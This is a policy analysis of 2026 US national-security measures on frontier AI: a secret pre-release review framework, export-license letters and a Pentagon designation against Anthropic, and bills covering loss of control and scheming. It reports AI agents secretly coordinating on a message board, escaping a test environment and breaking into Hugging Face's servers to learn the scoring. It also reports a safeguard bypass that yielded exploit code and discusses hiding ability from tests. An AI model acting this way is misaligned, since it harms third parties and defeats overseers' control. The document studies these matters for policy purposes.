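The order's cyber threshold would probably also catch most of the general-purpose models that worry biologists, because models that are very good at hacking are usually very good at other things. But the order does not instruct examiners to look at anything besides cyber capability in these models. A specialized biology model that could not hack would never reach the examiners.

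### What leaked from the framework

The agencies met their 1 August deadline. The order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework, and policymakers had expected to see details. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete but would not describe it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, the official said that leaving the details unclassified did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone".

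White House staff took a group of companies through the document the next day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Companies had sent back changes to an earlier draft, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version, so even the participants are relying on memory.

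Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes mostly from people who spoke anonymously after that meeting. In Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, they described a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. Under the order, by contrast, only a cyber score matters. "National security risks" could easily include biological weapons, and a determined official could stretch the phrase to loss of control. However, the framework does not clearly define that phrase or "state-of-the-art". One source told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The framework may therefore be broader than the order or just as narrow, depending on who applies it.

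The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This fits poorly with the claim that security rules concentrate on China, because many of the best open models are Chinese. The simplest explanation is that the scheme depends on companies wanting the government's favor, and a source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* said China does not care about that. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution offered a political explanation, that the administration seems to fear an oligopoly of closed American companies more than Chinese competition. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported in early August that officials were considering extending the framework to open models, but the administration has not announced an extension.

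The sources also said that during a review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Access for the company's own employees would be limited, and officials from several agencies would take part. They encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible.

The final copy had no process for companies to report incidents publicly when an unreleased model causes harm, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*. Congress has not created one either. Some states have reporting laws, but Axios found that they would not cover an event like the Hugging Face breach.

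### The Hugging Face breach as a test

The breach of July 2026 is a good test of the order because it involved the capability that the order measures. Nolan reported that OpenAI researchers traced its origins to early May, when agents in an evaluation of an unreleased model were struggling with security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where agents shared partial solutions and divided up work. In July, models in internal testing escaped their test environment and gained access to Hugging Face's servers.

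OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, to investigate. They found from about 1,300 transcripts that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and some 700 had joined the attack, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit filed in its lawsuit over the framework. METR thought the agents acted mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. No foreign state or criminal directed them, so the breach combined a dangerous capability with misalignment.

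If OpenAI had submitted the model under the order, the NSA's tests might well have detected the capability, since a model whose agents can break into a major technology company would probably score high. But hundreds of agents working together may achieve what one agent cannot, and outsiders do not know whether the NSA tests agents in groups.

The review would probably have come too late in any case. Developers submit models shortly before release, but these agents were already working inside OpenAI while it was still testing them. The first notes appeared a month before Trump signed the order. Even if the framework had been in force all year, reviewers would have had nothing to examine until OpenAI chose to submit a nearly finished model.

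The limits on employees' access come closest to addressing the problem. Nolan observed that they seem to restrict a company's use of its own unreleased model, which many earlier governance proposals overlooked. But they apply only during the government's review. Neither the order nor the leaked terms require a developer to isolate its test environments or watch for coordination among agents in the months before the review. A cyber benchmark also would not have shown that the agents might attack Hugging Face unasked.

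Other parts of the order could have helped a little. The clearinghouse might have led someone to fix flaws that the agents later used, although the White House announced it only in the month of the attack. The instruction to prosecutors targets people who use AI to commit crimes, so it fits poorly with software that acted without a person's direction. Ropes & Gray, though, advised companies to check whether their agents could make them liable under computer-crime law.

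Other developers have had breaches like OpenAI's. Anthropic confirmed that its models had broken into other organizations' systems three times, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had done so after a contractor misconfigured a test. Britain's government-run AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations when it tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in July with some safeguards switched off and access to the internet. A federal review could therefore also cause an escape, so the leaked requirement for high-security storage is sensible.

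The security frame explains only part of the gap. A focus on adversaries helps explain why the order covers how well a model can hack but not whether it might attack unprompted. The timing problem, however, comes from tying review to release, and a civilian agency could make the same mistake.

### What the government withheld, and on what grounds

Protect Democracy requested the framework from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. The government at first responded quickly, producing 132 pages by mid-September. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these pages revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides also reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses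 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

In a letter on 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records, 60 pages in total, on the White House's AI pre-release review framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and its index, which lists each record without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November, three months after officials finished the framework.

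FOIA lets agencies withhold records only under specific exemptions. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, and Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information. Exemption 5 covers internal advice and other privileged communications.

| Material | Why it might be secret | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
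| Test items and the NSA's threshold | The order classifies the benchmarking | None, because Protect Democracy did not ask for them |
| Framework for covered models, 7 pages, 31 July | The government now claims a national-security danger | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order, 7 pages, 24 May | Legal advice and internal discussion | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 46 pages | Partners' names come from confidential customer lists | 1, 3 and 4 |

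The claim that the framework is classified is hard to reconcile with the official treating it as unclassified in August. It is also hard to reconcile with officials showing it to company staff, unless everyone at that meeting had a security clearance. Officials may have classified the document later, or only part of it may be classified. But an agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, and according to the letter, no part of the 60 pages can be separated.

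The other grounds for withholding the framework look weaker. The government bases its Exemption 3 claim on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats. The act does not obviously protect procedures that officials wrote themselves. Exemption 5 ordinarily covers deliberations that lead up to a decision, not the final decision. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a separate request and told the Daily Signal that the agencies involved have no executive privilege.

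Protecting company secrets is a better reason to withhold the messages about trusted partners. A developer's customer list is valuable to its rivals, and the developer might stop cooperating if the government published it. But officials could publish the criteria for choosing partners without naming any customers.

The May draft of the executive order could help show whether framing or opposition narrowed the final text. If the draft also covered biological weapons or loss of control, someone removed those dangers during negotiations, and opposition would explain the narrow scope better than framing would. If it never covered them, framing is the likelier cause. The government also identified this draft as its record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, so withholding it leaves that authority unexplained.

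### What secrecy changes for everyone else

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that when national-security agencies use AI, the usual overseers find it harder to tell whether officials are acting lawfully and competently. The two black boxes are the agencies, which do much of their work out of public view, and AI systems, whose results even their makers struggle to explain. Deeks is mainly concerned with the government's own use of AI, but the framework creates a similar problem for commercial products, because officials use a hidden process to assess models that nobody fully understands and that millions of people may then use.

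Protect Democracy argues that Congress cannot oversee a program whose terms and legal basis it has not seen. GOLD EAGLE depends on liability protections in the 2015 act that were due to expire at the end of September, so Congress had to consider extending them without knowing how the clearinghouse worked. State lawmakers faced a similar problem, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), because California was working on its own AI standards without having seen the federal framework.

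A company that fails to become a trusted partner would struggle to challenge that decision in court. It cannot easily show that officials broke their own rules if it has never read them, and the order creates no legally enforceable right. Londoño (2026) writes in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that it is also unclear whether a developer would remain liable for damage if it made a false safety claim and the government still approved the model.

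Outside researchers mainly lose the chance to find mistakes. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected that the public cannot judge the quality or relevance of the benchmarks, or see who is shaping the framework. Ibrahim also said that if governments used harmful capabilities in these models, "we wouldn't know". That concern is stronger because the NSA, the agency in charge, spies on foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so it has its own uses for a model that hacks well.

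On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face breach, and METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day. Other developers could use these to compare their safeguards with the ones that had failed. But as Protect Democracy notes, they could not find out whether the government's review tests for the same failure, or whether their fixes conflict with federal requirements. The framework did not require OpenAI to publish anything, so the next company to have a breach may not disclose what happened.

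Companies that have not seen the framework have to decide whether to join a scheme they have not read. Some may prefer to be left out, since they avoid the burden of a review while they try to catch up with the leaders. But smaller and open-source developers told Nolan that customers might come to favor "government-approved" closed models. In a letter to Trump on 9 September, more than two dozen groups led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology similarly warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and help them capture their regulator. The signers ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

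The public has to take the government's word whichever way a decision goes. Londoño points out that people may suspect favoritism when officials clear a model and political punishment when they block one. In Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared the framework with bank regulation. Outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation, and savers need to know that their bank meets strong standards, even if they never read an examiner's file.

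### How much has to stay secret

The administration has given little public defense of keeping the framework unpublished, beyond citing national security and saying that the document is still evolving. But there is a serious case for secrecy. If the test items were public, developers could train models on them, and a score would no longer show what a model can do on unfamiliar problems. A developer who knew the exact threshold could adjust a model to fall just below it. Attackers could also learn from the items, because a good test of hacking contains attacks that work. Criminals might use detailed results to choose a product. And since the scheme is voluntary, companies may share less if they expect officials to publish what they learn.

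Most critics accept much of this. Londoño agrees that the government should hide details that could help someone carry out an attack. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favors light regulation, told the Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide "how the program works". Protect Democracy does not seek the classified benchmarks or thresholds, and the September letter allows for withholding some portions.

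The case for publishing the procedures is strong. A description of who conducts a review, which dangers they look for and how a company can appeal would give an attacker almost no useful information. Publication also seems unlikely to help anyone cheat. Developers have the strongest motive to game the review, and the leading ones have already seen the framework. Most of the people it is hidden from have no model to submit. The framework is still changing, but agencies often publish drafts and revise them.

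The threshold is a harder case because an exact score may need protection, but officials could describe in words the level of ability that concerns them, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. OpenAI already does something like this when it rates its models against its own levels of cybersecurity risk, and it released Astra as the first to reach the highest level. A developer that wanted to stay below such a threshold would have to make its model worse at hacking or train it to hide its ability during tests. Secret test items are a reasonable defense against hidden ability, and they work just as well when the threshold's description is public.

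Officials could also publish summary results, such as which dangers they tested for and whether the model crossed the threshold, once defenders had repaired any flaws the tests exposed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, published reports on the models it evaluated until officials told it to stop. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. His office later sent the letter withholding the framework.

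## Two national-security orders against Anthropic in 2026

The June executive order invited companies to cooperate and explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement. But older security powers bind companies whether or not they cooperate, and officials used those powers against Anthropic in 2026. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred the military and its contractors from using Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In June the Commerce Department required a license before any foreign person could use the two newest Claude models.

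### The export-license letter

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which run on the same underlying model, on Tuesday, 9 June. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity, while Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale. The company received Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. that Friday. Its main requirement, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), was that Anthropic apply for an individual license before it exported, re-exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever that person was. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that the company faced financial and civil penalties if it did not comply.

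The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Export rules treat anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as a foreign person, so the letter covered engineers on work visas but not those with green cards. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that such a ban bars most engineers at American labs from using their own best models, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, since some foreign-born staff are citizens or permanent residents.

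Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night, though Lutnick had not ordered a worldwide shutdown. Its older models kept running. People who defend computer networks lost access to Mythos along with everyone else.

Both sides agree on what prompted the letter but disagree about how serious it was. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

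The government's account comes mostly from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his statements alongside Anthropic's. Sacks said that the bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. On his account, the government sent the letter reluctantly, as a last resort. An administration official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within a few weeks. Officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), which mentions reports of a South Korean telecommunications company.

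Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and the flaws minor, and said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. It also warned that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. Two and a half weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model the company had tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code from the Amazon report.

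Anthropic's test results are the most specific evidence available, and they make the reported bypass look like a poor reason to withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people. They don't show whether a determined attacker could have used the same approach to get more from Fable. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a way to unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

### Why the letter needed no public rulemaking

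Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need a license to leave the country. BIS would ordinarily change the general rules by publishing a proposal and taking comments. It can avoid that delay by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires that company to get a license for a certain kind of transaction. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. A long comment period would have given sellers time to ship their stock.

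Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a regulation covering items at risk of diversion to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, and the other is a provision of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The order required licenses for every foreign person in the world, on the same terms for a British hospital as for a Chinese military agency. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using those grounds so broadly, though it thought the worry about foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities.

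It is also unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never receives the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a "deemed export" happens when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner, and that BIS has not traditionally counted the use of cloud software as a release. BIS published three advisory opinions to that effect between 2009 and 2014. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS did not already have that power.

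Commerce could reply, as Rozenshtein suggests, that some of a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build or use something already on the control list. It could also argue that access lets foreign companies copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers (distillation). The Harvard essay argues that this second reply is unpersuasive, because the rules on deemed exports exclude compiled software even though a skilled person can sometimes work back from it to the source code. Rozenshtein nevertheless considered the legal framework plausible on its face.

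Four members of Congress, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology for control. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Commerce had judged them by the same standard, and who would decide when Anthropic could restore access. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

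### How Commerce lifted the controls

Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, granted a partial exemption. More than 100 American companies and government agencies on an attached list could use Mythos again, including their foreign employees, and so could Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable, the version with stronger safeguards, remained under the license requirement, presumably because anyone could buy it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and that nobody outside the talks knew how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

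Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. By then the company had trained an additional classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers found little to suggest that the original safeguards had been inadequate.

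The June 30 letter was conditional on Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that Lutnick could reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic separately promised early access for government testers, a share of its computing power, and staff to work alongside the testers. The company presented much of this as a continuation of earlier voluntary work, but it made these promises to a department that had just taken its best products off the market.

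OpenAI also accepted limits that month. On the day of the partial exemption, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said officials had asked it to do so. Anthropic's experience very likely played a part in that decision, so the power to stop a model by letter also gives officials leverage over companies that have not received one.

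OpenAI's treatment is also relevant to whether the letter was a reprisal. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the letter as another attempt to punish Anthropic, whose executives had been publicly attacked by Sacks and a senior Pentagon official. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the motive was a grudge or "extreme national-security hawkery". Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing Mythos as too dangerous for general release. Officials asked OpenAI to limit its release as well, so their worry about hacking was probably genuine, but only Anthropic lost a model that was already on sale.

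In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Rasser attributes the episode to the government's lack of a standard process for judging frontier models and of proportionate remedies. Without them, the government turns to emergency export controls and private pressure. Officials could act quickly under existing powers but had no test to apply, and Anthropic had no published standard to meet to get its models back.

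### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024. The dispute began when the department wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 27 February, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Secretary Hegseth then posted that the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk. Neither post cited any legal authority, as Mortlock, Mosman and Levine advised government contractors three days later in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (2026).

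Hegseth followed the posts with formal designations under two procurement laws. One, section 3252, allows the Pentagon to exclude a risky supplier from defense contracts. The other, a 2018 supply-chain security act, could extend the exclusion to all federal contracts. Both let officials limit a supplier's role in other contractors' work. Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of these powers. Like the export letter, the designations took effect before any court had reviewed them. Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief that it received the formal determination under the 2018 act on 19 March, sixteen days after the date on the document.

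Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with different results.

| Date in 2026 | Section 3252 designation (federal court in California) | 2018 act designation (appeals court in Washington) |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin blocks it temporarily | |
| 8 April | | Three judges decline to pause it |
| 27 August | Lin sets it aside | |
| 25 September | | The same three judges uphold it, 2-1 |
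| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

Lin was skeptical of the government's evidence, writing that "the record is slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to her ruling, the original orders banned defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. In early September the Pentagon told the appeals court that Lin's ruling had no bearing on the other case because the two designations were "distinct agency actions" (MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026)).

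The appeals court was already reluctant to intervene in April. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but weighed what it called a contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to use Claude was a national-security risk. They also found that the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, rather than over Anthropic's support for AI regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

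Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. As of 20 November, the full appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that day that the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. Until the court rehears the case, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work its contractors do for it.

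### A developer's influence as a security risk

The Pentagon's argument starts from the restrictions developers build into their models. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the appeals court noted that Claude had more than once refused government users' requests. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation already under way. A military that relies on such a model might find in the middle of an operation that the model will not do what an officer needs, because of either an existing restriction or one the developer has added in an update.

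The judges in the majority also doubted that testing Claude would remove this risk. At the May hearing, Katsas said the AI the military will need in three months "will be totally different from the AI of today" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). He also called the model unpredictable, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). If nobody can fully inspect a model and its maker keeps changing it, the customer has to rely on the maker's intentions, and the Pentagon thought it could not rely on Anthropic's.

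Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the sound point that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses makes operations uncertain. Thayer accepts that the company is free to criticize the government and to decline its business. Even Lawfare, which thought the designation exceeded the law, granted that Claude raised real questions about the supplier's reliability.

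But Anthropic's ability to change how Claude responds to soldiers is mainly a reason for the Pentagon not to buy Claude, and the Pentagon could have ended the contract. A supply-chain designation also restricts other companies and suggests that the supplier is a threat rather than unsuitable. Henderson saw no evidence of "maliciousness" and called the decision "a spectacular overreach". The concern about changes to Claude also applies to any developer that trains and updates a closed model. Anthropic differed in stating its limits openly and refusing to drop them. If officials designate companies for declared limits, developers have a reason to keep quiet about theirs, and buyers are worse off when they don't know about restrictions.

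### What officials did not have to ask

Measured against the four kinds of danger used to compare rules, both orders were narrow.

| Kind of danger | Export-license letter | Supply-chain designation |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and foreign access | Central: use by foreign persons, especially military intelligence services | Not at issue |
| Weapons-relevant capability | Central: help with hacking once someone bypasses the safeguards | Not at issue |
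| Misalignment and loss of control | Not examined | Considered only as the military's loss of control to the developer |
| Societal harms | Not examined | Part of the dispute, but no one had to assess them |

The export letter arose from a complaint that a safeguard had failed in a product sold to the general public. American criminals could have used the same bypass, and a license requirement for foreigners would not have stopped them. They lost access only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones. Export law regulates where products go and who receives them, so Lutnick had to describe the danger as diversion to foreign military intelligence.

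None of Lutnick's three June letters, as reported, required anyone to check whether the models might attack a system without a user's request. Anthropic has since confirmed three break-ins by its own models, which shows that the concern was plausible. The promise to address "security risks associated with the models" could cover such behavior, but Commerce has not explained what it expects.

The designation came closer to the subject of misalignment, because "unpredictable" and "black box" are terms that alignment researchers also use. But Anthropic intended the refusals that troubled the Pentagon, so they were not misalignment in the usual sense. The designation did not require anyone to test Claude or its replacement for unintended behavior. A competitor's model that follows every lawful order under its contract may be just as hard to inspect.

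The dispute also concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons, two uses of AI that could seriously affect the public, and the Pentagon did not have to justify either. It held that the law should set the limits on these uses and that a supplier should not add its own. That is a defensible view of who should decide in a democracy, but it depends on the law being adequate, and neither procurement statute required Hegseth to show that it was. The majority left the balancing of risks to the President and the Secretary. Anthropic lost a customer for refusing to drop its own restrictions on these uses, so the security power did more than leave societal harms out of consideration.

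Industry lobbying is a weak explanation for these gaps, because officials issued both orders over Anthropic's objections and didn't have to win a vote in Congress or bargain away parts of a bill. The administration's dislike of broader regulation may have influenced what officials chose to ask. But even a Commerce Secretary who wanted to know whether Fable would misbehave on its own would have found little help in the export rules, which concern who receives a technology and what that person might do with it.

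## Security bills that name different dangers

Lawmakers writing a new bill can name any danger they like, while officials acting under an existing export law are limited to the dangers it covers. Three recent bills and one revoked executive order all rely on national security for their purpose, their legal authority or the agency in charge, but the risks they cover differ widely. The narrowest covers cyberattacks and weapons. The other three also cover models that deceive people or escape human control, so national-security framing can include loss of control if drafters write it in.

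### Mandatory review by the NSA

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 18 September 2026. The bill would require developers to give the NSA full access to the most powerful models before release (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). The agency would evaluate each model for its potential use in cyberattacks or in developing chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

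This is a stronger rule than Executive Order 14409, which is voluntary and measures only cyber ability. But every danger Mills lists is something a person might do with a model, not something a model might do unprompted. The summary is short, and the bill's own definitions may be wider. For instance, the summary omits nuclear weapons, which American security texts usually list with the other three.

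Gottheimer's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, called the bill "AI Safety" legislation. Readers evidently can't rely on a sponsor's label to tell what a bill covers.

### Testing by the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a much broader bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on 29 September 2025. It applies to companies that train systems using more than 10^26 calculations, starting when they take steps toward the training run. They would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The ban on releasing models without complying also covers open models, which the June 2026 framework exempts.

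Because the duty starts with training rather than shortly before release, the department could have examined agents like those behind the Hugging Face breach while they were still inside OpenAI, if it had asked in time. The threshold is also public. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different one, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by law.

The program in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill defines this as a loss-of-control scenario, scheming behavior, a risk of weaponization by an adversary, a threat to critical infrastructure, or "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". An attempt at any of these also counts.

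The definitions of a loss-of-control scenario and of scheming both cover dangers that can arise without an enemy. The first includes a system that "pursues goals that are different from those intended" by its designers or operators, which is very close to the usual meaning of misalignment. It also includes systems that subvert shutdown mechanisms or change their own safety constraints without permission. Scheming means deceiving designers or operators, for example by hiding "true capabilities and objectives".

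The loss-of-control definition may even be too broad, because only its last item, on unpredictable behavior, mentions harm. Read literally, it covers a chatbot that ignores an instruction to answer in French. Testers would have to decide for themselves which cases deserve attention.

The clause on civil liberties and labor markets could be read too narrowly, because "and" joins its three parts and a strict reader could require all three kinds of erosion at once. The program also tests only systems above the computing threshold, which would leave out most software that employers use to screen applicants. Still, Hawley and Blumenthal included civil liberties and jobs in a classified federal testing program, which is more than we would expect if the critics were right.

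The bill is weaker on what happens after a test. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found, but the bill bans release only for companies that refuse to take part or withhold materials, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had schemed throughout its tests. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to recommend to Congress a permanent oversight system, including any licensing requirements that the test results supported. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

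The bill would classify the department's evaluations and any independent third-party assessments, which would keep most of the testing out of public view. So a rule can cover many dangers and still leave outsiders unable to check how officials test for them.

This is arguably only partly a security bill. Its statement of purpose lists national security first, but the same sentence adds public safety, economic competitiveness, civil liberties and markets, and the Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee. Its breadth may come from the parts that have little to do with security, so a purely military bill is a better test.

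### Incidents at Pentagon suppliers

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced one such bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), on 2 June 2026, the same day Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It went to the Armed Services Committee. The bill would apply to the Pentagon and to companies that develop or provide frontier models for it. The Secretary of Defense would designate which models count as frontier, based on their "significant national security relevance".

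Gillibrand's bill defines a "covered incident" to include stolen weights, foreign spying, compromised supply chains and poisoned data. Its clause on theft also covers a form of loss of control, in which a model "autonomously attempts to exfiltrate such model weights", meaning that the model itself tries to copy them out of the company's systems.

A later clause covers "any materially concerning model behavior". Its examples include "deceptive behavior", evasion of safeguards, "unauthorized autonomous action", hacking, and abilities related to chemical or biological weapons. They also include automated research toward more powerful AI systems, a danger that few other security texts mention. The behavior counts only if the developer had not already disclosed it to the Pentagon, so a company that had once reported that its model sometimes deceives testers might not have to treat later deceptions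 as new incidents. Developers could also dispute which behavior is "materially" concerning.

Much of the bill regulates the Pentagon's own use of AI. Before the department used a high-consequence system in operations, a senior official would have to determine in writing that the department had tested the system realistically and had clear procedures for operators to "activate, deactivate, override, or terminate" its functions. Gillibrand's bill is much firmer than Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 defense law, which only requires a committee to assess override. The department would also normally have to notify the armed services committees at least 15 days before first using each category of system.

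The bill also designates AI analysis of people inside the United States as high-consequence, and its definition of high-consequence uses mentions civil liberties. A military bill can apparently cover a societal harm when the military might cause it, but this one would not cover a private employer's software.

### The revoked order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered far more subjects than any of the three bills. Its opening sections dealt with fraud, discrimination, lost jobs, privacy and consumer protection as well as security. But part of it relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Under that authority, developers of "dual-use foundation models" had to report to the government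 on training, test results and how they protected the models' weights.

The order defined these as large, general-purpose models that perform very well at tasks posing "a serious risk to security, national economic security, national public health or safety". Its three examples were help with weapons of mass destruction, help with powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The last example does not specify whether the model or its user does the evading, but it easily covers a model that deceives its developers. The order introduced the examples with "such as", so officials could have recognized others.

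Discrimination is not among the examples. The Biden administration cared about it, and the order mentions harm "from hiring to housing to healthcare", but the order addresses it mainly through instructions to federal agencies. A national defense law would have been a doubtful basis for making companies report on hiring bias. Officials might still have received some evidence of bias, because the order defines red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws) to include searching for discriminatory outputs.

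The critics are therefore partly right about this order. Its duty based on defense powers covers loss of control, but most societal harms are left to other parts of the text.

### Five invented incidents

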